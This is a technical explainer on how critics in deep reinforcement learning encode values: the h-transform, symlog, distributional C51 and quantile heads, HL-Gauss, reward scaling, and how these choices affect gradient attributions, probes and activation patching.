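When targets vary randomly by a small amount around a large value V, one round of averaging makes the decoded value too low by roughly the variance of the targets divided by 4(V+1) for the h-transform (ignoring ε) and by 2(V+1) for symlog. If the target is 900 or 1,100 with equal probability, the decoded value is only about 2.5 points too low with the h-transform and 5 points too low with symlog.

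### When training converges

Pohlen and colleagues' limit on the discount in random environments comes from the steepest slopes of h and its inverse, called their Lipschitz constants and written L_h and L_h⁻¹. Suppose two critics' raw outputs differ by at most d. After inversion, their values differ by at most L_h⁻¹d. Discounting multiplies this by γ, and applying h multiplies it by at most L_h. Each update therefore brings the two critics closer together, which makes it a contraction, if

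γ < 1/(L_h L_h⁻¹)

For the h-transform, L_h is ½ + ε and L_h⁻¹ is 1/ε, so the condition requires γ to be below about 0.02 when ε = 0.01. R2D2 and MuZero use ε = 0.001, which lowers the limit to about 0.002, far below their discount of 0.997. For symlog, no positive γ meets the condition, because the slope of symexp has no upper limit. Even if raw outputs stay between −20 and 20, γ would have to be below about two billionths.

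This condition is far stricter than necessary for games without negative rewards. A small change in the next state's raw output changes the target by a factor of

γ × (slope of h at r + γV)/(slope of h at V)

where V is the next state's decoded value. If rewards and values are never negative, then r + γV is at least γV, where the slope of h is at most 1/√γ times its slope at V. The factor is therefore at most √γ, so the update is a contraction at every discount below 1, provided the critic can represent any set of values. For symlog the same factor is also below 1, although only barely when values are large.

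Negative rewards can amplify errors in the critic's output. Suppose ε = 0.001, γ = 0.997, the next state is worth 10,000, and a penalty of 9,970 cancels its discounted value. A small error in the next state's raw output then becomes about 83 times larger in the target.

Convergence also doesn't mean that the decoded values are right. In every row of the table above, training converges to a value that is too low.

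### A different definition of value

It is possible to regard the decoded number as the correct answer to another question. van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019), in *General non-linear Bellman equations*, study equations of the form

v(s) = E[f(R, v(S′))]

where E stands for the average over chance, R for the reward and S′ for the next state. The ordinary value uses f = R + γv(S′), and the h-transform uses f = h(R + γh⁻¹(v(S′))). On their view, such an equation defines the values of the states, so v is a function of the chosen nonlinearity. They point out that the same is already true of the discount, so the value at γ = 0.99 isn't a bad estimate of the value at γ = 0.999.

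Suppose a critic is trained on complete returns, and its output for an uncertain return decodes to 0.73. A certain return of 0.73 would then have the same raw output. Economists call 0.73 the certainty equivalent of the uncertain return. With bootstrapping, the decoded value is a certainty equivalent computed one step at a time.

But the decoded number is still not an expected return, and what it predicts is hard to describe. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, object that the uses of nonlinear Bellman equations remain unclear because their solutions have no direct connection to the return. This also makes critics harder to compare. Two critics with different discounts have different values by definition, but the formula for the return relates them. When critics use different nonlinear transforms, the relation also depends on how random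 the environment is.

### The attitude to risk

An agent that picks the action with the highest transformed value maximizes the average of h(G), where G is the return. Both h and symlog are odd functions, meaning that h(−x) = −h(x), and both flatten as numbers move away from zero. For an uncertain gain, Jensen's inequality gives

E[h(G)] ≤ h(E[G])

so the agent ranks the gamble below a certain return with the same average. It is risk-averse. For an uncertain loss, write G = −L, where L is positive. Then

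E[h(−L)] = −E[h(L)] ≥ −h(E[L]) = h(−E[L])

so the agent ranks the gamble above a certain loss with the same average. It is risk-seeking.

In the 1% example, an agent using the h-transform would prefer a certain return of 1 to the gamble with an expected return of 10, because h(1) is 0.42 and the critic's raw output for the gamble is only 0.316. If the payoffs were losses, it would prefer a 1% chance of losing 1,000 to a certain loss of 1.

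When a gamble mixes gains and losses, even the sign of the decoded value can be wrong. A 1% chance of gaining 1,000 and a 99% chance of losing 5 has an expected return of 5.05, but averaging the h-transformed returns and inverting the result gives −3.5.

Fatemi and Tavakoli argue more generally that, within a state, the gap between the inverted value and the expected return depends on the action, so the action with the highest learned value may not be the best one. Van Hasselt and colleagues give an example with a nonlinear discount that replaces γv by (v+1)^γ − 1 for positive v. One action always leads to a state worth 1. The other leads with probability p to a state worth 2/p and otherwise ends the episode. Under the ordinary discount, the risky action always has the higher value, 2γ against γ. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the nonlinear discount gives 0.13 for the risky action and 0.41 for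 the safe one.

The agent's attitude to risk depends on where zero lies, and therefore on the rewards' offset. Adding a constant to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change the best policy, but it can turn losses into gains and so make a risk-seeking agent risk-averse.

The effect should be weaker in agents with a separate actor. *Horizon Imagination*, for example, trains its actor on the difference between a target in return units and the decoded value. If the critic's value for a state is too low, the baseline is lowered equally for all actions there, which doesn't favour any of them on average. Random rewards within the simulated sequence enter the target undistorted, and only the bootstrapped values introduce the gap between decoded value and expected return. This may be part of why a plain symlog critic works well there.

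### Do the benchmarks contain enough randomness to matter?

The simplest defence of curved transforms is that many benchmarks are nearly deterministic. An Atari game without added randomness always responds the same way to the same sequence of actions. In a deterministic environment, the fixed point of the h-transform is exact. Moderate randomness causes little error when values are large, as the example with 900 and 1,100 showed.

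This defence is reasonable for much of the published evidence, but Van Hasselt and colleagues note that the agent's random choices also affect nonlinear values. One-step Q-learning largely avoids this, because its target uses the best next action whatever the agent did. R2D2 and MuZero build targets from several observed rewards, so exploratory actions add randomness even in a deterministic game. Researchers also often test on a version of Atari with "sticky actions", in which the game repeats the previous action with probability 25% instead of taking the new one.

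### Correcting the gap with two step sizes

Another response is to correct the training itself, as van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) did for a logarithmic transform in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted agents to work with low discount factors, which usually fail when rewards are rare.

They proposed that the failure occurs because the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, varies too much between states. At a low discount, the choice of action matters far more next to the reward than 40 steps away. Neither the absolute nor the relative size of the gaps seemed to be the cause. In a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the ends, multiplying the rewards by 100 didn't improve performance at low discounts, and adding 100 to all values didn't hurt performance. A logarithm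 makes the gaps more even across states because it turns each factor of γ into an equal step.

Their transform is f(x) = c ln(x + γᵏ) + d. The constants c and d scale and shift the output, and k sets the smallest value that the critic can still distinguish, roughly that of a reward of 1 arriving k steps later. Each update then works as follows:

1. The algorithm computes the usual target U in return units, from the reward and the decoded value of the next state.
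2. It moves the current decoded value V a fraction β_reg of the way to U, which gives Û = V + β_reg(U − V).
3. It transforms Û and moves the raw output a fraction β_log of the way to f(Û).

If β_reg is 1, Û equals U and the method reduces to ordinary training on transformed targets. If β_reg is small, Û stays close to V, and the transform is almost linear between them, so averaging in the transformed space introduces little error. The product of the two step sizes acts as the overall learning rate.

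In the 1% example, β_reg has to be very small for the decoded value to come close to the expected return. With symlog as the transform and a very small β_log, the decoded value settles at 0.07 for β_reg = 1, 0.68 for 0.1, 6.3 for 0.01 and 9.6 for 0.001.

A logarithm can't take negative inputs, so the critic has one output for positive rewards and another for the size of negative ones. The readout inverts each output and subtracts the second result from the first. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that this difference converges to the true optimal values, even in random environments, if the product of the step sizes shrinks as ordinary Q-learning requires and one of those step sizes, β_reg, also goes to zero. On a random version of the chain with β_reg = 1, the error never came close to zero.

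They then added the method to DQN and tested this agent, LogDQN, on 55 Atari games with sticky actions. After tuning on six of the games, they used γ = 0.96 for LogDQN and 0.99 for DQN. They report strong results for LogDQN despite its horizon of only 25 steps, although much lower discounts, such as 0.1 and 0.5, did no better. These results support using the logarithm to train with lower discounts but give little evidence about the correction for randomness. They kept β_reg fixed at 0.1, contrary to the theory, and in the 1% example this value removes only a small part of the gap.

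### The later generalization

Fatemi and Tavakoli extended the method from logarithms to any smooth, invertible function whose slope stays between two positive limits and that bends in only one direction. They also allowed any number of outputs, each with its own transform and share of the reward, as long as the shares add up to the original reward. The readout inverts each output separately, then takes the weighted sum.

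They warn that a single output can't be interpreted on its own, for example as the expected return from its share of the reward. That seems too pessimistic once training has converged. All the outputs bootstrap from the action that is best for the total, so each should then predict the return from its share of the reward under the agent's overall policy.

Their theorem also relaxes the conditions on the step sizes, but it can't be right as stated. It requires only that the product of the two go to zero, which would allow a constant β_reg like LogDQN's. A constant β_reg of 1 meets this condition but turns the algorithm into the uncorrected update, which the same paper shows converges to the wrong values in random environments. The figure of 0.68 for β_reg = 0.1 is another counterexample, since it assumes a β_log close to zero. Van Seijen and colleagues' requirement that β_reg go to zero therefore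 still seems necessary.

Their practical contribution is an agent, LogLinDQN, whose transform is logarithmic for values up to about 1 and linear above that. A pure logarithm is so flat at large values that the critic's output hardly changes with the return, which explains LogDQN's poor results in games with frequent rewards, such as Skiing. On the same 55 games, LogLinDQN generally improved on the worse of DQN and LogDQN and came close to the better one. The linear section also shrinks the Jensen gap. Without any correction for randomness, the 1% state would decode to 7.1 under LogLinDQN's transform and to 0.002 under LogDQN's.

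## Distributional heads and the fixed range of returns they can represent

A distributional head predicts the probabilities of different returns rather than a single number. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced the best-known example, C51, named after its 51 bins. Its readout is a probability-weighted average in return units, so it has no Jensen gap as long as every return fits inside the range of its bins. But the designer must fix that range before training, and a range that suits one discount factor may be far too narrow for another.

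### How C51 builds its targets

C51 places 51 bins, called atoms, at returns from −10 to 10, spaced 0.4 apart. For each action, the network outputs a probability for every atom, and the agent usually picks the action with the highest average return.

C51 bootstraps from the next state's whole distribution instead of from its average:

1. The code finds the action with the highest value in the next state and takes its 51 probabilities.
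2. It moves each atom z to r + γz. Multiplying by γ shrinks the distribution towards 0, and adding the reward r shifts it.
3. It clips any result above 10 to 10 and any result below −10 to −10.
4. It projects the moved atoms back onto the fixed ones by splitting each atom's probability between its two nearest neighbours, as two-hot encoding does for a single number.
5. A cross-entropy loss trains the network to match the resulting probabilities.

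In one formula, the target probability of atom zᵢ is

Σⱼ pⱼ × max(0, 1 − |clip(r + γzⱼ) − zᵢ|/0.4)

Suppose the next state's return is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the reward is 1 and γ = 0.99. These returns become 1 and 4.96. The projection puts 0.25 on each of the atoms at 0.8 and 1.2, 0.30 on the atom at 4.8 and 0.20 on the atom at 5.2. The average is still 1 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98, because the projection preserves the average when all the shifted returns are inside the range.

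A code listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to a possible bug in step 4. The usual code finds the two neighbours by rounding down and up. If a moved atom lands exactly on a fixed one, both roundings give the same atom and both weights are 0, so the moved atom's probability is lost unless the programmer handles this case separately. Every clipped atom lands exactly on the top or bottom atom, so the bug is worst when returns fall outside the range.

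### The ceiling depends on the discount

Bellemare and colleagues chose the range of −10 to 10 in preliminary experiments on five Atari games. They kept the rest of DQN's training regime, including its clipped rewards and discount of 0.99, so returns could lie between −100 and 100. The atoms covered only a tenth of that range.

A steady reward of r per step reaches the ceiling of 10 when r + 10γ ≥ 10, or r ≥ 10(1−γ). This threshold is 0.1 at γ = 0.99, 0.03 at γ = 0.997 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999. An Atari agent makes about 15 decisions per second, so at γ = 0.99 it hits the ceiling if it scores every two-thirds of a second. At γ = 0.999, scoring every seven seconds is enough. Keeping C51's other settings while raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore makes the range ten times too small for the same play.

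The three-state loop from the first section has an average reward of 1, which is far above the ceiling at all of these discounts. The table compares the loop's true values with those of a fully trained C51 critic.

| γ | True values of A, B, C | C51's values of A, B, C | True A minus B | C51's A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 101.0, 99.0, 100.0 | 10, 9.80, 9.90 | 2.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.997 | 334.3, 332.3, 333.3 | 10, 9.94, 9.97 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
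| 0.999 | 1,001.0, 999.0, 1,000.0 | 10, 9.98, 9.99 | 2.00 | 0.02 |

The critic still ranks the states correctly, which is perhaps why saturation is easy to miss. Its values now depend only on how many steps remain until the next reward. If the loop's reward were 30 instead of 3, all of C51's numbers in the table would stay the same, so no readout of them can recover the true values.

Longer training doesn't help either. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that convergence depends on the update combined with its projection, and the point they converge to already includes the clipping. Bootstrapping over several steps also leaves the ceiling unchanged. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) adds n observed rewards to γⁿz and still clips the result to the range before projecting it. For a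 constant reward, the sum exceeds the ceiling under the same condition as with one step.

When rewards are random, C51's value is too low even before the expected return exceeds the ceiling. If each step gives a reward of 1 with probability 10%, the expected return at γ = 0.99 is exactly 10, which equals the ceiling. Clipping reduces the returns above 10 and leaves those below it unchanged, so C51's value settles at roughly 8. A large probability on the top atom is a sign of this underestimate. If there is also no probability on the bottom atom, the value is best read as a lower bound on the expected return.

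C51 still played very well, with a median score over 57 Atari games of 178% of human performance, against 79% for DQN. Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that clipping DQN's values in a similar way made it significantly worse in most games. One likely reason is that C51 clips each possible return separately, while DQN clips only their average. Suppose the next reward is 1 and the next state's return is 10 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise. DQN's target would be 1 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, which clipping reduces to 10, the same as if there were no risk. C51's target keeps 5% of the probability near 1, and its average is 9.55. A saturated C51 critic can therefore still give a lower estimate when the agent might lose, even though it no longer measures how much the agent is winning.

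### Quantile heads have no ceiling

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) removed the fixed range in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*. Their agent, QR-DQN, learns the returns themselves and fixes their probabilities, whereas C51 learns probabilities for a fixed set of returns. For each action, QR-DQN outputs 200 returns, each with probability 1/200, and their average is the action's estimated value.

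Each output estimates one quantile, a return that the actual outcome falls below with a given probability τ. The loss multiplies underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1−τ. At τ = 0.9, an underestimate adds nine times as much loss as an overestimate of the same size, so the output settles at a value that 90% of the returns fall below. To build the targets, the code computes r + γθ for each of the next state's 200 outputs θ, with no need to clip or project the results.

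The outputs therefore include the full factor 1/(1−γ). With a reward of 1 at every step, all 200 outputs equal 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. An interpreter has to account for the discount and any scaling of the rewards, but not for the head itself. The same holds for implicit quantile networks (IQN), a later DeepMind method in which the network receives τ as an input and outputs the return at that quantile. Its readout averages the outputs for many values of τ.

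Quantile heads are limited in how rare a return they can represent, rather than how large. The state from the previous section pays 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise 0. Of QR-DQN's 200 quantiles, the top two lie above the 99th percentile, so they output 1,000 and the average is the correct 10. With 32 quantiles, the number Dabney and colleagues used in a small gridworld test, the highest lies at about the 98th percentile, so all 32 outputs and their average are 0.

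Curved transforms do less harm to quantile heads. A quantile of the transformed returns is the transform of the same quantile of the original returns, because an increasing function preserves their order. If a designer trains a quantile head on h-transformed targets, inverting each output before averaging leaves no Jensen gap. This holds exactly only for the plain quantile loss. The better of Dabney and colleagues' two versions smooths the loss near zero, so its outputs aren't exact quantiles.

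That version had a median score of 211% and a mean of 915% on the 57 games, compared with 178% and 701% for C51. The two methods differ in their loss as well as their range, so we can't tell from these results how much the ceiling lowered C51's scores.

### How the spread of returns grows with the horizon

A distributional head can also represent how uncertain a return is, and the discount γ affects this uncertainty differently from how it affects the average return. *On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation* (Gerstenberg, Neininger and Spiegel, 2023) includes the simplest case, an environment with a single state. In that case, the return G has the same distribution as R + γG, where the reward R is independent of the G on the right.

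Write m for the average reward and v for its variance. The average return is m/(1−γ), as before. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and multiplying by γ multiplies a variance by γ². Therefore Var[G] = v + γ²Var[G], and

Var[G] = v/(1−γ²)

The standard deviation of the return is the square root of this variance. Dividing it by the average return gives (√v/m) · √((1−γ)/(1+γ)), where √v/m is the same ratio for a single reward. The next table uses rewards with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

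| γ | Average return | Standard deviation | Spread relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 | 22.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 12.9 | 3.9% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 22.4 | 2.2% |

When γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the average return grows tenfold but the standard deviation of returns grows only about threefold, because high and low rewards partly offset each other over a longer horizon. A critic with a longer horizon can therefore predict a distribution that looks much narrower relative to its average, even though the environment is no more predictable.

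A categorical head can lose the shape of the return distribution if its designer widens the range in proportion to the horizon. Suppose each reward is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. At γ = 0.99, a range of −100 to 100 with 51 atoms spaces the atoms 4 apart, and the return's standard deviation is 3.5. At γ = 0.999, a range of −1,000 to 1,000 spaces them 40 apart, but the standard deviation is only 11.2, so most of the distribution falls between two adjacent atoms.

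The square-root rule depends on independent rewards. If rewards stay correlated throughout the agent's lifetime, as when an early choice traps it in a good or bad region, the spread of returns grows as fast as their average and the relative spread doesn't shrink.

### What the bin probabilities mean

C51, MuZero and DreamerV3 all output probabilities over bins, but only C51 trains them to represent the distribution of returns. In MuZero and DreamerV3, the two-hot target encodes a single number. That number includes the critic's average value for a later state, so it leaves out any uncertainty about what happens after that state.

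Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 or 0. If the toss happens on the next step, a two-hot critic's targets are 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so it learns two peaks. If the toss is 50 steps away and the critic bootstraps after every step, the next state's value is always the same average, so the critic learns a single peak at a return that never occurs. C51 passes both possible returns back from state to state, so it learns two peaks in either case.

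For the independent rewards in the last table, the error appears as the following standard deviations, ignoring bin width. The DreamerV3 calculation assumes an imagined sequence of 15 steps and a target for its first state.

| γ | True return | Two-hot, one-step targets | Two-hot, DreamerV3's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.997 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.999 | 22.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

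Only the true spread grows noticeably with the horizon. DreamerV3's bins hide even the little spread that the targets contain. Near a return of 333, the neighbouring bins are at about 289 and 338, so even a perfectly certain value between them looks uncertain.

Hafner and colleagues suggest that a categorical critic helps with rare rewards because the returns have two peaks, but DreamerV3's output can show both peaks only if the imagined sequence is long enough to reveal whether the reward arrives. When the reward is hundreds of steps away, the training target uses the critic's own average prediction for everything after the sequence ends, which merges the peaks. Because the head predicts the distribution of these training targets, a single peak is no evidence that the return is predictable, though two peaks may be real.

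C51's probabilities also need careful interpretation. Bellemare and colleagues noticed that the learned distributions were often close to a bell curve, although Atari games are deterministic, and they suspected that the projection was the cause. The projection can add a lot of spread. Suppose a state whose return is certain to be 8 lies 69 steps ahead, with no rewards on the way. At γ = 0.99, the return from the current state is then certain to be 4. Each projection keeps the average but spreads the probability a little, and after 69 projections the distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

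In Pong, C51 learned two peaks around the moment of a reward because the exact timing depends on information the agent can't see. The second peak stayed after the reward had arrived, since the agent's input doesn't include past rewards. Both DeepMind papers also stress that the distribution describes randomness in the returns, not the agent's uncertainty about its own estimate, so a narrow distribution in an unfamiliar state doesn't show that the critic is right.

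### HL-Gauss and the case for classification

HL-Gauss, which Imani and White proposed in 2018 for ordinary regression, also encodes a single number. It centers a bell curve with standard deviation σ on the target and gives each bin the share of the curve's area inside it. With bins one unit wide and σ = 0.75, HL-Gauss encodes a target of 3.7 as 0.05, 0.34, 0.46, 0.13 and 0.01 on bins 2 to 6. Two-hot encoding would put 0.3 on bin 3 and 0.7 on bin 4, and both encodings average 3.7.

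A training setting determines the baseline spread of the predicted distribution, so even a fully predictable return produces a standard deviation of about 0.8 bins. With bootstrapped targets, any further spread comes only from uncertainty about the next step.

Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, used HL-Gauss to find out why categorical critics work. They trained DQN on 60 Atari games for 200 million frames with squared error, two-hot, HL-Gauss and C51 losses. The discount was 0.99, and the two-hot and C51 versions used 51 bins from −10 to 10. HL-Gauss did best, followed by C51, while two-hot did worse than squared error.

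C51 did not beat HL-Gauss, which it should have done if modelling the return distribution were the main benefit. Farebrother and colleagues conclude that the cross-entropy loss probably matters more. They also trained a critic with the same softmax output under a squared error and found no gain, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come from keeping values within a fixed range.

They then replaced the squared error with HL-Gauss in larger systems, where the gains were substantial:

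| Setting | Reported gain from HL-Gauss |
|---|---|
| Atari, one game at a time, mixture-of-experts network | about 30% |
| Atari, many tasks at once | 1.8 to 2.1 times the performance |
| Wordle, with a language model | 40% |
| Simulated robot manipulation | 67% |

In chess, they compared against a simpler classification target and report a 70% improvement in the gap to the engine that supplied the training values. The fixed range is not a problem there because the critic predicts a number between 0 and 1.

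They attribute the advantage to classification coping better with noisy and changing targets. Without sticky actions, HL-Gauss and the squared error performed about equally. The advantage also mostly vanished when the critic evaluated a fixed policy from recorded data. In a separate test, they trained networks on image-based targets whose average rose in steps from 0 to 32. The squared-error network gradually became slower to fit new targets, while the categorical networks didn't. This is relevant to any critic whose values rise as the agent improves, but the bins in that test ran from −40 to 40, so the targets never left the range.

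The paper's formula for two-hot encoding swaps the two weights, so a target of 3.7 would decode to 3.3. Its sample code for HL-Gauss reads values from the bin centres, so with 51 bins over −10 to 10, the highest value it can return is about 9.8. The code also doesn't clip targets. If a target lies several bin widths outside the range, its Gaussian has no measurable mass inside the range, and the code divides zero by zero. This wouldn't happen on Atari with rewards clipped to at most 1 and γ = 0.99, because no target would exceed 10.7, which is less than two bin widths above the range.

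### Scaling rewards to fit the range

*A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls C51 inappropriate for practical use, partly because its range of returns often needs readjusting when the size of the rewards changes. Later agents reduce the need for this by keeping the range fixed and rescaling the rewards automatically.

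Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this in SimbaV2, an agent for simulated robots with 101 atoms from −5 to 5. The code keeps a running discounted sum G of past rewards, as PPO's reward scaling does, and also remembers the largest sum so far, G_max. It then computes

scaled reward = r/max(√(Var[G] + ε), G_max/5)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The paper prints the update of the sum as (1−γ)G + r, probably a misprint for γG + r.)

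The first term in the maximum sets the spread of the returns to about 1. The second keeps large returns inside the range, which is needed because an agent that consistently does well has high returns that hardly vary. If the return is always close to 100 with a standard deviation of 2, dividing by the standard deviation alone gives about 50, ten times the top of the range. Lee and colleagues saw this on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where targets left the range and the training loss collapsed.

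With a steady reward of 1 and very long episodes, the divisor is 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. The critic's value is 5 in both cases, so only the divisor reflects the horizon. Multiplying the value by the divisor restores the effect of the horizon, if the divisor was saved. The result still isn't quite a return, because SimbaV2 builds on SAC, whose critic also counts a bonus for keeping actions random. A heuristic picks the discount for each task, so two SimbaV2 critics can differ in γ even if nobody changed a setting.

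The bound can also fail. G starts from zero in every episode, so with a reward of 1 per step, 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.999, it never exceeds 632. If the critic bootstraps past the time limit, however, the true value is 1,000. The divisor is about 181, so the scaled value is 5.5, which is above the ceiling. Scaled returns can also be too small. If one episode has a return ten times the usual size, ordinary returns occupy only about a tenth of the range for the rest of training, because G_max never falls.

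Lee and colleagues tested the agent's parts by removing or replacing them on 57 tasks. The full agent averaged 0.892, compared with 0.868 without the bound, 0.852 without any reward scaling, and 0.846 with a squared error instead of the categorical loss. The confidence intervals overlap, so these averages are weak evidence for the effect of any single part. Removing the bound had the largest effect on the 21 easier tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where it lowered the score from 0.874 to 0.824.

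A single divisor may not be enough when one critic is trained on several types of robot. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes QWM, an agent based on DreamerV3 that learns to control many kinds of four-legged robot whose reward formulas and penalties differ. For each type of robot, QWM computes DreamerV3's percentile scale S from the returns and divides the rewards by max(1, S), so that robots with large rewards don't dominate training.

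DreamerV3 applies this scale only to the actor, but QWM divides the rewards themselves, so its critic predicts returns in different units for each type of robot. If the divisor is 2 for one robot and 40 for another, a value of 3 after the usual readout means a return of 6 for the first and 120 for the second. Plain DreamerV3 failed to learn a usable policy for the mixed group of robots, but it lacked both the reward scaling and the explicit descriptions of each robot's body, so this published comparison does not show how much the scaling helps.

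## How the output scale changes gradients, probes and interventions

Researchers have three main tools for studying how a critic arrives at its values. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each input or internal feature. A linear probe estimates a quantity from a layer's activations z (the numbers the layer computes) using a fitted formula, written wᵀz + b in *Progress Probes P²* (2026). Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a run on a different input and measures how the output changes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) used activation patching to find which parts of the chess network Leela matter for its choice of move.

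With each tool, we have to choose a number to explain. In a critic, this can be the raw output or the value in return units, and the choice can change the result.

### From raw gradients to value gradients

By the chain rule, the gradient of the value is the gradient of the raw output multiplied by the slope of the readout. PopArt's readout multiplies the raw output by σ and adds μ, so its slope is σ, and μ doesn't affect the gradient.

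The slope of an inverse function is 1 divided by the slope of the original function. For the h-transform, the factor at a value v is therefore 1/h′(v), where

h′(v) = 1/(2√(|v|+1)) + ε

With ε = 0.001 and v = 10, this gives 1/(0.151 + 0.001), or about 6.6. For plain symlog the factor is |v|+1.

| Value | PopArt | h-transform, ε = 0.001 | Plain symlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | σ | 2.0 | 1 |
| 10 | σ | 6.6 | 11 |
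| 100 | σ | 20 | 101 |
| 1,000 | σ | 60 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | σ | 167 | 10,001 |

Rescaling multiplies every entry of one state's gradient map by the same factor, so the map keeps its shape. The factor differs between states, so averages over states change. Suppose a coin has a value gradient of 2 in a state worth 10, and an enemy has a value gradient of −50 in a state worth 1,000. In return units, the enemy's gradient is 25 times as large. Under symlog, the gradients become 2/11 ≈ 0.18 and −50/1,001 ≈ −0.05, so the coin looks more important.

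Averaging raw gradients from a critic with a curved transform gives high-value states less weight than they have in return units. Multiplying each gradient by the factor that converts it to return units before averaging restores that weight. The raw symlog average is still meaningful because it roughly measures percentage changes in value.

The discount also affects raw gradients through this factor. In a continuing task, a longer horizon can leave the value gradients nearly unchanged, but it raises v by increasing the offset. The raw gradients then shrink by the same factors as the raw gaps between states in the three-state loop.

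*TDHook* (Poupart, 2025), which presents a software library for interpreting networks, divides each gradient map for a chess network's value output by the map's largest absolute entry. This cancels the readout's factor, so the raw output and the value would give the same map. The normalized maps also can't be used to compare the strength of the gradients in two positions.

### Squared and integrated maps

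Some methods are more sensitive to scale than a plain gradient. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the screen and measure the patch's importance to the critic as

½(V(original frame) − V(blurred frame))²

The importance score squares the difference between two critic outputs, so rewards ten times larger give scores a hundred times larger. For the same reason, a map made from PopArt's raw output has to be multiplied by σ² to recover the original scale. If the critic uses a nonlinear transform, both outputs have to be decoded before subtracting.

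Greydanus and colleagues draw the critic's map in red and the actor's in blue on the same frame. The actor's map comes from the network's scores for the actions, so the balance of red and blue depends partly on the size of the rewards. They also compare frames, and describe the critic in Breakout as relatively inactive until the agent begins to tunnel through the wall of bricks. With a raw symlog output, a rise in the value would itself dim the red map. In describing the training, they give γ = 0.99 but no reward scale.

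*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) uses integrated gradients. This method raises all of a hidden layer's activations in a straight line from zero to their actual levels and adds up the gradients along the way. The resulting attributions sum exactly to the critic's value minus its value at zero activation.

With PopArt, multiplying an integrated-gradients map of the raw output by σ gives the map of the value. With a curved transform, no single factor converts one map to the other, because the readout's slope changes along the path. Suppose a symlog critic's raw output first rises from 0 to 3.5 because of feature A, then from 3.5 to 7 because of feature B. Each feature gets 3.5 in the map of the raw output, but in the map of the value A gets about 32 and B about 1,064. A map of the value therefore has to integrate gradients of the decoded value.

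An integrated attribution map can also include the offset. In the three-state loop at γ = 0.999, if zero activation gives a value of 0, the attributions for states A and B sum to 1,001 and 999. The two maps then share almost all of their attribution, and subtracting one map from the other removes the shared part. Hilton and colleagues avoided most of this problem because zero activation in their network gave a roughly average value.

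"Understanding RL Vision" pooled attributions from a few thousand frames to find recurring patterns, such as those for coins and buzzsaws. Doing the same with attributions computed from a critic's raw symlog output would give high-value frames little influence on which patterns emerged.

### Why a categorical critic has no fixed value direction

For a categorical critic, write lᵢ for the logit of bin i, pᵢ for its probability and bᵢ for its position in return units. The value is V = Σ pⱼbⱼ. Raising lᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1−pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects gives

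∂V/∂lᵢ = pᵢbᵢ − pᵢ Σ pⱼbⱼ = pᵢ(bᵢ − V)

Raising a logit therefore raises the value if its bin lies above the current value and lowers it if the bin lies below. In DreamerV3, raising the logit of the bin at 111.7 increases the value when the value is 100 and decreases it when the value is 200. At a value of 100, with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29 on the bins at 95.2 and 111.7, the gradients of the value with respect to those two logits are −3.4 and +3.4. The gradients for all the logits sum to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

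This formula applies when the readout averages in return units. MuZero and the 2023 version of DreamerV3 average in the transformed space, so for them bᵢ is the bin's position in that space, V is the average there, and the result has to be multiplied by the factor from the table above.

The last layer computes each logit as wᵢᵀz plus a constant, where wᵢ is the weight vector for bin i. The direction in which the activations z raise the value fastest is therefore

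Σ pᵢ(bᵢ − V)wᵢ

This direction changes from state to state because the probabilities and the value do. When two neighbouring bins hold all the probability, this direction points along the upper bin's weight vector minus the lower bin's. A value of 100 lies between the bins at 95 and 112, while a value of 1,000 lies between the bins at 872 and 1,021, which have different weights.

The shortcut of multiplying each weight vector by its bin's position and adding the results gives a badly misleading direction for a trained DreamerV3 critic. The outermost bins, at ±485 million, dominate the sum but have almost no probability. The direction is exact when every bin has the same probability, as in a newly initialized critic.

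A critic with a single linear output has a fixed direction, its last layer's weight vector. This is true of PopArt with one task, R2D2's output for a given action, and plain symlog critics, but how much a step along that direction changes the value still depends on the readout's slope. Quantile heads also have a fixed direction because their value is a plain average of linear outputs.

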